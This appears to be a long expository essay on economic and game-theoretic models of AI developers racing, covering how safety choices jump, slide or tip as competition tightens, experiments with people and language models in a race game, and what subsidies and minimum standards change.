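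For five of the models, Pham and colleagues give the percentage of unsafe choices at each maximum risk. These are rounded to the nearest percent in the table, and the figures for people leave out the first round.

| Player | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 64 | 56 | 56 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100 | 80 | 70 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100 | 72 | 54 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84 | 71 | 63 |
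| GPT-5.4-nano | 58 | 50 | 57 |
| GPT-5-nano | 12 | 15 | 15 |

Claude Opus 5 came closest to an all-or-nothing rule. It chose Unsafe in almost every decision at the lowest risk and in almost none at the highest. Its overall Unsafe rate of 33 percent is the rate expected of a player who is always unsafe at a risk of 0.1 and always safe at 0.6 and 0.9. That strategy maximises the joint payoff at 0.6 and 0.9 and comes close to the maximum at 0.1.

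An evolutionary model that Fernández Domingos and Han built for their experiment also switches abruptly, but at a higher risk. According to Pham and colleagues, with strong imitation it predicts 99.2 percent unsafe play at a risk of 0.1, 98.0 percent at 0.6 and 1.9 percent at 0.9. Participants showed no such switch, and Fernández Domingos and Han could fit their data only by making imitation much weaker and random changes of strategy more common.

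Most of the models also varied less than people did. Pham and colleagues sorted the human players into four types by how they played, and 39 percent were "cautious starters". When they sorted the models' runs into the same types, 99 percent of GPT-5-nano's runs were cautious starters, compared with at most 2 percent for each of the three Gemini models. GPT-5.4-nano was an exception, with runs of all four types.

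These policies depended heavily on the prompt. The researchers also told some models to play as an executive with a given attitude to risk. Changing the description from most cautious to most risk-seeking raised unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points. In races with three, four and five players, the two OpenAI models' rates of unsafe play did not rise or fall steadily with the number of rivals. The payoffs in each round also changed with the number of players, so these runs do not isolate the effect of competition.

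It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested comprehension in detail on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model that was not among the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time, but correctly worked out the next state of the race only 22 percent of the time and expected payoffs only 17 percent. Irrelevant wording could also affect its choices. When the letters P and Q replaced Safe and Unsafe, changing the story around the game altered its play if P stood for Safe, but not if Q did. Larger models may do better, but each risk level in the table rests on only ten races per model, so the figures describe particular models and prompts, not AI systems in general.

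### Two buttons and a sliding scale

A choice between two options does not show what a player would choose if more were available. In the version of the threshold example where safety has a gradual benefit, with r = 1 and a rival at half safety, a developer gets 0.400 at s = 0 and 0.475 at s = 0.5. If those are its only options, it chooses half safety, but it would do better at s = 0.4, where it gets 0.480. An observer who saw only the forced choice would wrongly conclude that the developer was unwilling to cut its precautions.

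In the game used in the human experiment, Fernández Domingos and Han find that always being safe is not an equilibrium at any of the three risk levels once they add strategies that can be unsafe just once. At a maximum risk of 0.9, always being safe looks very stable in the two-strategy benchmark, because a player who is always unsafe against a safe rival gets 12.2 instead of 59. But in a nine-round race against that rival, a player who is unsafe only in the first round stays half a step ahead, wins the prize and faces a setback risk of only 10 percent, for an expected payoff of about 99. Among their four strategies, the only equilibrium at 0.9 is for both players to start safe and copy each other, which deters the single unsafe choice because the rival would answer it in the next round.

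When players repeatedly choose between safe and unsafe play, they can set their overall level of safety almost anywhere between none and full. Each unsafe round adds the same half step of progress and the same amount of setback risk, so the tradeoff between performance and safety over a whole race is linear. Pham and colleagues find that individual rates of unsafe play were spread across almost the whole range at every risk level. If a linear tradeoff were enough to push people to the extremes, most would have played safe in nearly every round or in almost none.

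This is limited evidence against the simple corner argument. The payoff in the experiment is multiplicative, and a lead of half a step is enough to win, so partial safety can be a sensible choice even on a straight frontier. Some players may also have chosen partial safety because they were experimenting, responding to their rivals or choosing at random, not because they preferred it. A better test would give some pairs two buttons and others a slider, with the same payoffs, and vary the size of the prize. If players with the slider still moved to the ends as the prize grew, the options on offer could not explain the result. Neither of the 2026 studies included this comparison.

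## Racing, pacing or pausing: choosing speed over time

A real developer can speed up or slow down at any time, rather than choosing its precautions only once. Models that allow this often produce extreme choices, for the same reason the straight frontier did. If each extra unit of speed changes the payoff by the same amount, the best speed at that moment is either the maximum or zero.

Woodward's (2024) economics lecture notes, *Optimal control with constraints and MRAP problems*, give a simple example. A saver can consume or reinvest the income from an asset, but can't spend the asset itself, and wants to maximize total consumption by a final date. If the asset returns 5 percent a year and the final date is 60 years away, a dollar reinvested with more than 20 years left adds more than a dollar to later consumption, and a dollar reinvested after that adds less. The saver therefore reinvests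 all the income for the first 40 years and consumes all of it for the last 20, never splitting a year's income between the two.

The all-or-nothing rule has an exception. Woodward also describes a firm whose machines wear out. It invests as fast as it can until it reaches its most profitable size, then invests just enough to stay there. *Average Optimal Control of Uncertain Control-Affine Systems* (2025) gives the general rule for such problems. The best choice is the maximum when the gain from a little more is positive and the minimum when it is negative. The best choice can lie in between only while the gain stays at exactly zero.

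### A race against a rising safety threshold

Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that each choose a speed, a, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). They can change speed at any time. A firm's capability is the sum of its past progress. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research or how prepared institutions are, rises at a constant rate g between 0 and 1, whatever the firms do.

There is no risk while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster can happen at any moment, and the hazard (the rate at which disasters occur) either stays constant or rises with the distance above the threshold. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. A firm that pauses above the threshold stays at risk until the threshold rises to its level.

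Firm i earns profits at the rate

e^(αA_i − βA_j),

where A_i and A_j are its own and its rival's capability. α measures how much a firm's own progress raises its profits, and β how much its rival's progress lowers them. α is larger than β, so both firms' profits rise if they advance together. Firms discount future profits at a rate r. Development costs nothing, so a firm slows down only to reduce the risk or to influence its rival.

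Let D be the leader's distance above the threshold, G its lead over the other firm, and V the value of its future profits, scaled by the profit each firm would earn if both were at the leader's capability. In Fudenberg and Koh's equation for V, the leader's speed appears only in the term

a·[∂V/∂D + ∂V/∂G + (α − β)V].

The bracket adds up the effects of being further above the threshold, having a larger lead and earning higher profits. It doesn't depend on a, so the leader races if the bracket is positive and pauses if it is negative, except at the threshold itself. Racing is best just below the threshold, where progress carries no risk. If pausing is best just above it, the leader can stay on the threshold by moving at speed g, which Fudenberg and Koh call pacing.

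The analysis uses two strategy profiles built from these three speeds. In the racing profile, both firms always move at speed 1. In the pacing profile, a firm that is behind races to catch up, while the leader chooses its best reply, which may be to slow down at once, to race for a while and then pause, or to race forever.

| Position of the two firms | Speed |
|---|---|
| Below the threshold | 1 |
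| On the threshold | g |
| A little above it | 0 until the threshold catches up, then g |
| Far above it | 1 forever |

Firms far above the threshold keep racing because a pause would leave their profits flat for a long time while the risk continued. For example, suppose α = 2, β = 1, r = 3 and g = 0.5, with a constant hazard of 0.9 above the threshold. By Fudenberg and Koh's formulas, the dividing line is then about 0.062 above the threshold. Firms just below that line pause for 0.12 units of time, with an 11 percent risk of disaster, and are safe from then on. Firms just above it never slow down, so a disaster is eventually certain.

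### When firms race and when they pace

The results depend on the effective hazard, the constant hazard at which racing from the threshold would be worth as much as it is under the actual hazard, which may rise. Fudenberg and Koh look for Markov perfect equilibria, in which each firm's speed depends only on the current capabilities and threshold.

| Effective hazard | With α = 2, β = 1, g = 0.5 | Result |
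|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Below 0.5 | Racing is an equilibrium, and no equilibrium has firms that start level on the threshold pacing forever |
| From (1 − g)(α − β) to (1 − g)α | 0.5 to 1 | The racing and pacing profiles are both equilibria |
| Above (1 − g)α | Above 1 | The pacing profile is an equilibrium and the racing profile is not |

The lower cutoff comes from comparing joint pacing with joint racing. Two firms that pace forever each get 1/(r − g(α − β)) per unit of current profit. If both race and the effective hazard is λ, each gets 1/(r − (α − β) + λ). Joint racing is worth more when λ is below (1 − g)(α − β). Either firm can secure at least the joint-racing payoff by racing alone, because its rival can never get ahead of it, so joint pacing can't last when λ is below this cutoff.

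The upper cutoff comes from asking whether a leader should slow down when its rival will race whatever the leader does. A leader that paces avoids risk for a while but loses its lead, which is worthwhile only if λ is above (1 − g)α.

Raising β, the harm that a rival's progress does, lowers the first cutoff. If β rises from 1 to 1.5, the cutoff falls from 0.5 to 0.25, so firms can sustain pacing at a lower level of risk. This is surprising because β resembles enmity, and greater enmity reduces safety in the models of Armstrong and colleagues and of Emery-Xu and colleagues. In those models, a developer that cuts its precautions gains on rivals whose choices stay the same. Here, the rival sees the change and can respond at once, so a firm that starts racing can count only on what it would get if both raced. A higher β makes that outcome worse because each firm's progress cancels more of the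 other's profits. It hurts firms less when both pace, because they advance more slowly.

β doesn't affect the second cutoff, because a rival that always races does the same harm whatever the firm does. A higher β therefore makes pacing possible in more cases, but doesn't rule out racing in any. This assumes that the effective hazard stays the same, which it does if the hazard is constant above the threshold. If the hazard rises with distance, changing β also changes the effective hazard.

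Between the cutoffs, a firm's best speed depends on what it expects its rival to do. In Fudenberg and Koh's example, the effective hazard is 0.9 and the leader is on the threshold, 0.1 ahead of its rival. If the leader races at once, it gets 0.345 per unit of its initial profit. If it slows to speed g until the rival catches up and both then pace, it gets 0.370 by their formula. But if the rival keeps racing after catching up, the leader has to race again and gets only 0.340, so slowing down is worthwhile only if the rival then paces too.

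Firms can also base their speed on past conduct. Each can pace until either firm stops pacing, then race forever. This threat is credible when the hazard never exceeds the second cutoff, and Fudenberg and Koh show that it then sustains permanent pacing exactly when pacing is worth at least as much as joint racing. When the hazard is below the first cutoff, no such threat helps if firms discount the future heavily enough. With α = 2 and β = 1, r plus the effective hazard must exceed 5 for this to hold. Both firms then race forever in every equilibrium that starts with them level on the threshold.

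Faster safety progress also favours pacing. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the cutoffs fall from 0.5 and 1 to 0.2 and 0.4. But if the hazard rises in proportion to the distance above the threshold, and rises slowly enough, racing remains an equilibrium no matter how close g is to 1.

### Hidden progress

Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms that keep new models internal for a time L before deploying them. A model affects profits and risk only once the firm deploys it, and the rival can't see it until then. A firm that starts racing in secret can therefore build a lead of (1 − g)L before its rival responds.

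Racing is an equilibrium at any lag. Pacing is never an equilibrium when the hazard is below the first cutoff, and always can be when the hazard is at or above the second. If the hazard is between the two cutoffs and stays below the second at every distance, pacing can be an equilibrium only up to a maximum lag, L*. The table applies the paper's formula to the same example, with a constant hazard above the threshold.

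| Hazard | Longest lag at which firms can sustain pacing |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.09 |
| 0.8 | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 |
| 1 | No limit |

The maximum lag rises with β in this example. At a hazard of 0.9, raising β from 1 to 1.5 lengthens it from 0.61 to 0.68. A higher β makes a secret lead more valuable, but it also makes the race that follows its discovery more harmful to the firm that caused it. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators who track a company's internal models could shorten the lag in practice. The model leaves out any danger from internal models before deployment, so it covers only how secrecy affects the firms' incentives.

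Slow detection has a similar effect in an earlier model. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) let each firm either continue at full speed or stop for good. Risk comes only from advancing the technology, so it ends when both have stopped. If each firm immediately sees when the other stops, both stop by the time the percentage gain in profits from further progress falls below the added risk of disaster. If detection is slow enough, racing forever is also an equilibrium, because a firm that stops can't expect its rival to follow soon. With faster but imperfect detection, both firms eventually stop in every equilibrium, but each would like the other to stop first, so they may continue past the point where they would otherwise have stopped.

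### Labs that choose one speed for the whole race

The labs in Gan's racing model can't switch between racing and pausing, because each keeps the same research share throughout and has a fixed safety share. Three racing labs, each with a research share of 50 percent, finish in 18 months. They take 69 months under a common rule that maximises their joint payoff.

Gan describes the calibration as illustrative. The 18 months is an assumption taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, while the 69 months is a result of the model. The 69 months corresponds to a research share of only 0.06 percent, which is enough to finish because computing power doubles every six months. By month 69, 0.06 percent of a lab's computing power is more than the lab's total at the start.

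A research share of 50 percent is an interior solution that depends on the assumed effect of a month's delay. Delay gives labs more time to learn about safety before they reach each level of capability, but it also exposes them to each level for longer. Gan measures both effects in cumulative hazard, H, where the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). At that share, one more month lowers H by about 0.108 through learning and raises it by 0.026 through exposure, a net reduction of about 0.083.

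A racing lab will delay another month only if the saving is at least 0.083. Under the common rule, a saving of 0.0025 is enough, because labs no longer compete for the prize or ignore the harm they do to one another.

Gan assumes that the saving rises with the research share. A lab going faster than the equilibrium would gain by slowing down, and one going slower would gain by speeding up, so labs settle at an intermediate speed. If the saving instead falls as research speeds up, the incentives reverse and push labs to the extremes. Gan also checks what happens under other inputs.

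| Change to the baseline | Saving from a month of delay | What racing labs do |
|---|---|---|
| None | Rises with the research share | Choose 50 percent |
| Safety research is three quarters as productive | Peaks at a share of 74 percent, but never reaches 0.083 | Choose 95 percent, the maximum |
| The full-speed race takes 9 months | Peaks at a share of 16 percent, then falls | Choose 95 percent, if the contest is as decisive as in the baseline |
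| Safety research achieves nothing | Negative at every share | Have no reason to slow down |

In the 9-month case, Gan also looked for a decisiveness that would make labs settle at 50 percent again, but none works. At the value that satisfies the usual equilibrium condition, 50 percent is a minimum of the payoff, and a lab whose rivals choose it would do better by slowing almost to zero or by going to 95 percent. No decisiveness supports a 50 percent share when the full-speed race is shorter than about 13 months. The saving doesn't have to rise over the whole range for labs to settle at 50 percent. In one variant it peaks at a share of 68 percent and then falls, but 50 percent still passes Gan's direct checks.

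Gan's result also depends partly on the assumption of a constant share. In Gan's equations, the hazard at each moment is a constant plus a term proportional to the pace of progress, and taking computing power from customers does not lower a lab's payoff. If a lab could vary its research from month to month, its payoff would be linear in its pace at each moment, as it is for Fudenberg and Koh's leader. The lab would then tend to alternate between pausing and full speed, despite the square-root returns to research. Those diminishing returns would favour a steady pace only if the lab also valued other uses of the same computing power.

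### What extreme speeds mean for the whole race

Suppose two firms both start at the threshold in the example above, with g = 0.5 and a constant hazard of 0.9 above the threshold. The following plans all last two units of time and have the same average speed and final capability.

| Plan for both firms | Time above the threshold | Probability of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Speed 0.5 throughout | 0 | 0 |
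| Pause for one unit, then race for one | 0 | 0 |
| Race for one unit, then pause for one | 2 | 83% |

Full speed is harmless if a long enough pause comes first, but a pause after a race removes much less risk. The length of each phase can matter too. If the hazard instead rises in proportion to the distance above the threshold, with a slope of 6.4 as in one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, racing for one unit of time and then pausing for one gives a 96 percent risk. Ten short cycles of racing and pausing reduce this to 27 percent, because the firms never get far above the threshold.

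Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, studies a plan of this kind for a single lab. The lab first puts all of its computing power into safety research, then does the same capability research it would have done at full speed. After a year's wait, its computing power has grown enough that this capability research takes one eighth of the total instead of half, and the rest can stay on safety. The plan leaves a catastrophe risk of 8 percent, compared with 75 percent at full speed, even though Gan assumes that safety research is less productive under the plan.

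In Gan's racing model, the best constant research share that delays the labs by no more than a year leaves a 47 percent risk. Timing explains only part of the difference between this and the learn-first plan, because the learn-first plan also puts far more computing power into safety and gives customers nothing for the first two years.

Even when firms either race at full speed or stop, their total risk can be partial and change smoothly with conditions. In Fudenberg and Koh's stopping model, suppose that each month of progress raises a firm's profits by 2 percent, and that the monthly hazard starts at zero and rises by 0.1 percentage points with each month of development. If each firm immediately sees when the other stops, both race for 20 months and then stop, with a total risk of 18 percent. If the hazard rises twice as fast, they stop after 10 months, with a total risk of about 10 percent.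 The firms' behavior differs only in the stopping date, which varies continuously with how fast the hazard rises.

This smoothness fails when the alternative to pausing is racing forever, as it was for the firms on either side of the 0.062 line. A small difference in starting position changed their eventual risk from 11 percent to certainty. A developer's speed on a given date is therefore poor evidence of how safe it will be over the whole race. How far its systems are ahead of safety research on that date and whether it will stop are more informative.

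## How suddenly safety falls as competition tightens

A developer can end up with no safety after a sudden collapse or a long decline. As competition tightens, safety can fall in four patterns:

- **A jump.** This happens on a straight frontier with an additive payoff.
- **A steep but continuous fall.** Safety passes through every level on the way down, but within a narrow range of conditions.
- **A gradual slide.** Safety declines over a wide range of conditions. It may reach zero, as when a leader's safety shrinks in proportion to its lead.
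- **Tipping.** The whole group moves from a careful equilibrium to a careless one.

The table shows how a developer's safety level changes as a competitive weight rises from 0.8 to 1.25. In the three additive cases, the weight is a/b, the value of performance relative to safety, and γ is the curvature of the frontier. In the multiplicative race between two developers, the weight is r, the decisiveness of the contest.

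| Weight | Additive, straight line | Additive, γ = 1.1 | Additive, γ = 2 | Multiplicative race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1 | 0.93 | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| 1 | any level | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| 1.1 | 0 | 0.29 | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| 1.25 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.62 | 0.62 |

The table compares the pattern of the fall in safety but not its size, because a rise in r from 0.8 to 1.25 does not add the same amount of competition as an equal rise in a/b.

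Changing the weight in smaller steps shows whether safety jumps or only falls steeply. When the weight rises from 0.99 to 1.01, safety at γ = 1.1 falls from 0.56 to 0.51. When it rises from 0.999 to 1.001, safety falls by only about 0.005. Under the linear tradeoff, safety falls by 1 in both cases. This difference is useful only if conditions change slowly enough for someone to react partway through the fall.

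A gradual slide can do as much harm as a jump. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates the model of Armstrong and colleagues and gives each firm's expected payoff as

E[payoff] = E[safety]·(1/n + (1 − e)(n − 1)/n),

where n is the number of firms and e is enmity. With two firms at full enmity, each expects a payoff of half the expected safety level. If the firms become more evenly matched and expected safety gradually halves, their payoffs halve too. No firm has a reason to stop the slide alone, because each is making its best choice at every point on the way down.

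Safety can also stay constant for a while as competition tightens. Suppose another unit of safety is worth 12 to a developer below some threshold and 8 above it. The developer stops at the threshold whenever a unit costs between 8 and 12, so safety doesn't change if tighter competition raises the cost from 9 to 11. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) describes a similar threshold in a market where firms adopt AI technology from a provider and enough investment can drive some firms out. Investment in safety may then vary smoothly, stay at the threshold, or fall to zero if the firm exits.

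### Tipping through a shared risk

Suppose each of two developers either takes full precautions or drops them all. A developer that drops them gains g but creates a chance h of a disaster in which each developer loses D. The developers' risks are independent, and a second disaster does no further damage.

If a developer drops its precautions while its rival is careful, the total risk rises from zero to h, and the developer benefits if g is greater than hD. If the rival is careless, the total risk is already h, and a disaster caused by the developer matters only if the rival has not caused one. Dropping precautions then adds h(1 − h) to the risk, so the developer benefits if g is greater than h(1 − h)D. With h = 0.4 and D = 100, the cutoff for g is 40 when the rival is careful and 24 when it is careless.

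At g = 30, which lies between them, the payoffs are:

| Own choice | Rival careful | Rival careless |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | 0 | −40 |
| Careless | −10 | −34 |

Each developer does better by matching its rival, so it is an equilibrium for both to be careful and also for both to be careless. Which equilibrium occurs can depend on history. Suppose g rises slowly from 20 to 45 and then falls back, and each developer expects its rival to keep behaving as it has.

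| Gain from dropping precautions (g) | While g rises | While g falls |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | Both careful | Both careful |
| 30 | Both careful | Both careless |
| 45 | Both careless | Both careless |

Safety can last until g reaches 40, but once the developers have abandoned it, it returns only when g is below 24. It may also collapse well before 40, because anywhere above 24, a false rumour that one developer has dropped its precautions could lead the other to drop its own, and the first would then do the same.

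These two equilibria remain when developers can choose partial safety, if a developer's gain and its disaster risk both fall linearly as it adds safety. Its payoff is then linear in its own safety level, so it chooses full safety or none. At g = 30, it chooses full safety if its rival's safety level is above 0.375 and none if it is below. In the moratorium model of Roussel and colleagues, by contrast, the second equilibrium disappeared when states could choose any safety level.

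Tipping matters more when the risk h created by each careless developer is larger. With two developers, the lower cutoff is a fraction h below the upper one, which is 40 percent in the example. If h were only 1 percent, the cutoffs would be 1 percent apart, and the developers would in effect make an ordinary jump together. The gap also widens with more developers, because the lower cutoff with n developers is h(1 − h)^(n−1)D. In the example, it falls to 14.4 with three developers and 5.2 with five, while the upper cutoff stays at 40.

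Gan assumes a 75 percent risk of catastrophe when three labs race. If the labs' risks are equal and independent, each lab's risk is 37 percent, and the lower cutoff would be 60 percent below the upper one. With Gan's alternative assumption of 25 percent, each lab's risk would be 9 percent, and the lower cutoff would be 17 percent below the upper one. The gap between the cutoffs would be larger if the labs' systems tended to fail in the same circumstances, because one more careless lab would then add less to the total risk.

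This reasoning comes from research on security. *Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2002) models airlines that decide whether to screen baggage for bombs. Screening protects an airline from the bags it checks in itself, but not from those that other airlines transfer to it. In one example, an explosion costs an airline 1,000. Without screening, its own bags carry a 10 percent chance of an explosion, and a rival that does not screen adds a 20 percent chance. Screening is worth 100 to an airline if its rival screens, but 80 if the rival does not, because the rival's bags may cause the loss anyway. If screening costs 95, it is worthwhile for each airline only when the other also screens, so the outcome can be that both screen or that neither does.

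With ten airlines, there are two equilibria between about 82 and 100, a slightly narrower range than with two airlines, because a dangerous bag can reach only one other airline. In a computer network, one infected machine can endanger all the others, so the lower end of the range approaches zero as the network grows. An AI disaster that harms every developer is more like the computer network case.

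### Tipping back

In a later paper of the same name, Heal and Kunreuther (2004) show how one participant can restore safety for a whole group. Their example has three airlines, each with 1,000 to lose. Screening costs 85 for two of them and 200 for the third, whose unscreened bags are three times as likely to destroy another airline's plane. When nobody screens, screening is worth 63 to each of the first two airlines and 162 to the third. This is less than it would cost each of them, so none starts screening.

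If a regulator or trade association requires the third airline to screen, screening becomes worth at least 90 to each of the other two. It costs them 85, so both follow. The third airline also gains, because it now pays 200 instead of facing an expected loss of 352. If screening costs one of the other two 95 instead of 85, that airline waits until the one with the lower cost has started, then follows. Heal and Kunreuther call this a cascade.

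In the race between two developers, either one could restore safety at g = 30 by returning to full precautions and convincing its rival that it would keep them. At g = 45 this would fail, because the rival would do better by staying careless.

Heal and Kunreuther also show that tipping cannot happen if the harms from separate disasters add up. A rival's carelessness then does not change the value of a developer's own precautions, so the two cutoffs are the same. They also rule out tipping where firms benefit from each other's investment without investing themselves, as with research that others can copy. A developer whose rival publishes a useful safety technique has less reason to develop its own, so it does less as its rival does more. Developers may therefore match each other's precautions but rely on one another for safety research.

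Safety can fall suddenly when firms lose trust in each other, even if competition stays the same. Fudenberg and Koh found that racing and pacing can both be equilibria at intermediate levels of risk. In *Racing to Ruin*, they also consider firms that would each stop if the other did, but suspect that their rival may be a type that never stops. With low trust, every equilibrium ends in disaster. With intermediate trust, stopping at once and racing forever are both equilibria. With high trust, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever.

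At intermediate levels of trust, better monitoring reduces what a firm loses by waiting for proof that its rival has stopped, so the firm may prefer to wait instead of stopping first. A modest improvement in monitoring can therefore remove the equilibrium in which both firms stop at once, and a larger one can bring it back.

Fudenberg and Koh begin with an exchange at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, replied "I think so" when asked if he would advocate a pause that every competitor would join. Amodei agreed but thought an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. We can't tell from these answers whether the industry is in the range where tipping is possible, because in the example both developers prefer joint caution to joint carelessness at g = 30 and also at g = 45, where each gets 0 from joint caution and −19 from joint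 carelessness. At g = 30, a developer will be careful if it is assured that its rival will be. At g = 45, it would gain 5 by breaking an agreement to be careful, so the agreement needs enforcement. Amodei's emphasis on enforcement fits g = 45 better.

### What an industry average hides

Average safety can fall gradually even when each developer jumps from full safety to none. Suppose ten developers have straight frontiers and additive payoffs, and their switching points run from 0.80 to 1.25 in steps of 0.05. As the competitive weight rises, one developer after another drops all its precautions, and the average falls by 0.1 each time. At a weight of 1.02, five have full safety and five have none, for an average of 0.5. Ten identical developers on the γ = 1.1 frontier would have almost the same average at that weight, but each would have a safety level of 0.48.

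Two industries with the same average safety can differ in how often the winning AI is safe. Suppose two developers are on the frontier p = 1 − 0.8s, where p is a developer's performance and s is the chance that its AI is safe, and each wins with probability proportional to its performance. If both choose half safety, the winner's AI is safe half the time. If one chooses full safety and the other none, average safety is still one half, but the careful developer wins only one time in six, so the winner's AI is safe only 17 percent of the time.

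Averaging can also hide sudden drops within a company. A developer may remove all safeguards from one product after another while its total spending on safety declines smoothly.

Individual jumps can still affect how the average responds to a shock. *Aggregate Implications of Lumpy Investment* (Bachmann, Caballero and Engel) found that US investment responds about 50 percent more strongly to a shock at the peak of the business cycle than at the trough. A model in which companies invest occasionally and in large amounts reproduces this pattern. Safety could behave similarly. If five of ten developers switch at a weight of 1.02 and the other five at 1.5, raising the weight from 0.9 to 1 has no effect, but raising it from 1 to 1.1 cuts average safety in half.

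Gradual adjustment can also be mistaken for tipping when a shock hits all developers at once. If a rival's unexpected release raises the weight from 0.9 to 1.1 overnight, every developer on the γ = 1.1 frontier cuts its safety from 0.78 to 0.29. Yet no developer is responding to another's precautions, and each one's best choice still changes continuously with the weight.

When developers respond to one another, small differences between them can decide how many drop their precautions. Suppose one of ten developers drops its precautions whatever the others do, a second follows once one has done so, a third once two have, and so on. All ten end up with no safety. If the second developer instead waits until two others have moved, only the first drops its precautions, and average safety falls only to 0.9.

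Macy and Evtushenko (2020) found that, in cascades of this kind, a little randomness in individual behaviour makes the group's behaviour more predictable. In the example, if any remaining developer dropped its precautions by chance, the cascade would restart. The outcome would then be predictably unsafe and depend less on the second developer's exact threshold.

Randomness in people's choices can also make their behavior change gradually even when their incentives change sharply. In the evolutionary model that Fernández Domingos and Han fitted to their race experiment, the chance that a player copies a better strategy depends on the difference in payoffs multiplied by a parameter, β. Suppose the difference is 50 units, half of the race's prize. A player who compares the two strategies almost always copies the better one if β = 2, but does so only 62 percent of the time if β = 0.01, the value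 that best fits people's choices. A gradual change in behavior as risk changes is therefore only weak evidence that incentives changed gradually.

### Warning signs

If safety falls continuously, a partial decline gives some warning of the rest. On the γ = 1.1 frontier, safety has fallen from 0.93 to 0.78 by the time the weight reaches 0.9, and most of the fall is still to come. On the straight-line frontier, safety is 1 at a weight of 0.8 and still 1 at 0.999, so observed safety does not show how near the switch is. Tipping can be just as hard to predict, since both developers may take full precautions at both g = 20 and g = 39.

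Safety can hold steady at first and still fall gradually later. In the logistic contest of Emery-Xu and colleagues, two equal rivals at full enmity keep full safety until decisiveness reaches 2, then reduce it gradually.

Before the tipping point, the incentive to stay careful weakens even though safety stays the same. If its rival is careful, a developer in the example would lose 10 by dropping its precautions at g = 30, but only 1 at g = 39. The developers also become more sensitive to each other's lapses. At g = 30, a developer drops its precautions only if its rival's safety falls below 0.375. This threshold rises to 0.75 at g = 36 and 0.94 at g = 39. A brief lapse that would have had no effect earlier could then lead both developers to drop their precautions.

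Ecologists look for a related sign called critical slowing down, in which a system near a sudden shift takes longer to recover from small disturbances. A developer might show this sign if it corrected safety lapses more slowly when it had less to gain from correcting them. But Boettiger, Ross and Hastings (2013), in *Early warning signals*, conclude that some systems shift suddenly without slowing down, while others slow down without a sudden shift. They add that slowing is hard to detect statistically even when it occurs.

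Both exceptions can arise in race models. On the convex frontier p = 20 + 80(1 − s)², a developer switches from full safety to none when the value of full safety falls to 80. At a value of 81, a lapse from full safety to 0.9 still lowers the developer's payoff by 7.3, so it has a strong reason to correct lapses until just before it abandons safety. On the γ = 1.1 frontier, the best choice at a weight of 1 yields only 6.5 percent more than either full safety or no safety, so a developer might correct lapses slowly even though its best choice never jumps.

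*Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data* reports that such signals are of limited use even for lakes. They are harder to apply to AI companies, because there are only a few leading developers and their products and rivals change every few months. Estimates of what a developer would gain by cutting safety, and of what it expects its rivals to do, would be more informative than a record of steady safety.

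Developers' behavior when competition eases can help show whether an earlier fall in safety was an ordinary jump or tipping. A developer that made an ordinary jump restores its precautions as soon as conditions return to its switching point. After tipping, developers stay careless until conditions are much better than they were when safety collapsed. But a delay alone does not prove tipping, because a company that has dismissed its safety staff also needs time to rebuild the team.

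## What the shape changes for safety research and regulation

A safety subsidy may not change the choice of a developer that has chosen full safety or none, but any increase in the subsidy raises the safety of a developer that has chosen partial safety. In the additive race between two developers with M = k = 1, h = 0.1 and D = 100, both drop all precautions on the straight frontier p = 1 − s once the prize is above 20. Suppose the prize is 24, and a government pays each developer x for full safety and a proportional share for partial safety. On the straight frontier, the slope of a developer's payoff in its own safety is then 10 + x − 12, so it chooses full safety if x is above 2 and none if x is below 2. On the concave frontier p = 1 − s², with the same endpoints, it chooses s = (10 + x)/24, up to a maximum of 1.

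| Subsidy for full safety | Safety, straight frontier | Safety, concave frontier |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.42 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.46 |
| 1.9 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 2.1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.63 |
| 14 | 1 | 1 |

A government that tried a subsidy of 1 on the straight frontier would see no response and might wrongly conclude that subsidies don't work. The attempt would cost the government nothing, because no developer would earn the subsidy. On the concave frontier, each developer receives 1 from a subsidy of 2, and about five sixths of that is for precautions the developer would have taken anyway.

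The effect of a subsidy depends on whether the developer is at a corner, meaning full safety or none, and developers on a straight frontier do not always choose a corner. With the multiplicative payoff and a lead of 0.5 guaranteeing victory, two developers on the straight frontier each choose safety s = 0.5 + x/V, where x is the subsidy and V is the prize. A subsidy worth 5 percent of the prize therefore raises safety from 0.5 to 0.55.

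The subsidy also has to be for safety itself. Cheaper computing power can make developers more or less careful, as Jensen and colleagues found.

### Minimum standards

A minimum standard raises safety only if it is above the level developers would otherwise choose. At a prize of 24, a minimum of 0.5 raises safety from 0 to 0.5 on the straight frontier and from 0.42 to 0.5 on the concave one. A minimum of 0.3 raises safety to 0.3 on the straight frontier but has no effect on the concave one, where developers already choose 0.42.

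Developers can gain from such a rule. On the straight frontier, a minimum of 0.5 raises each developer's payoff from −8 to 2.

Each developer would gain even more by secretly breaking the rule, so the standard needs enforcement. Suppose it requires full safety. Skipping the last tenth gains a developer 0.2 on the straight frontier and 1.28 on the concave one, where the last precautions reduce performance most. If inspectors catch this shortfall one time in four, deterring it takes a fine above 0.8 on the straight frontier and above 5.1 on the concave one. A strict standard on a concave frontier therefore needs either inspectors who can detect small shortfalls or very large fines.

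Inspectors also need something to measure. Gan notes that computing power is easy to detect and count, and that cloud providers can tell whether a customer is training a model or running one. It is harder to tell safety research from capability research, and safety research can also advance capability. If the law required developers to use a minimum share of their computing power for safety, as the AI Futures Project proposes, a developer could relabel some of its capability research as safety research.

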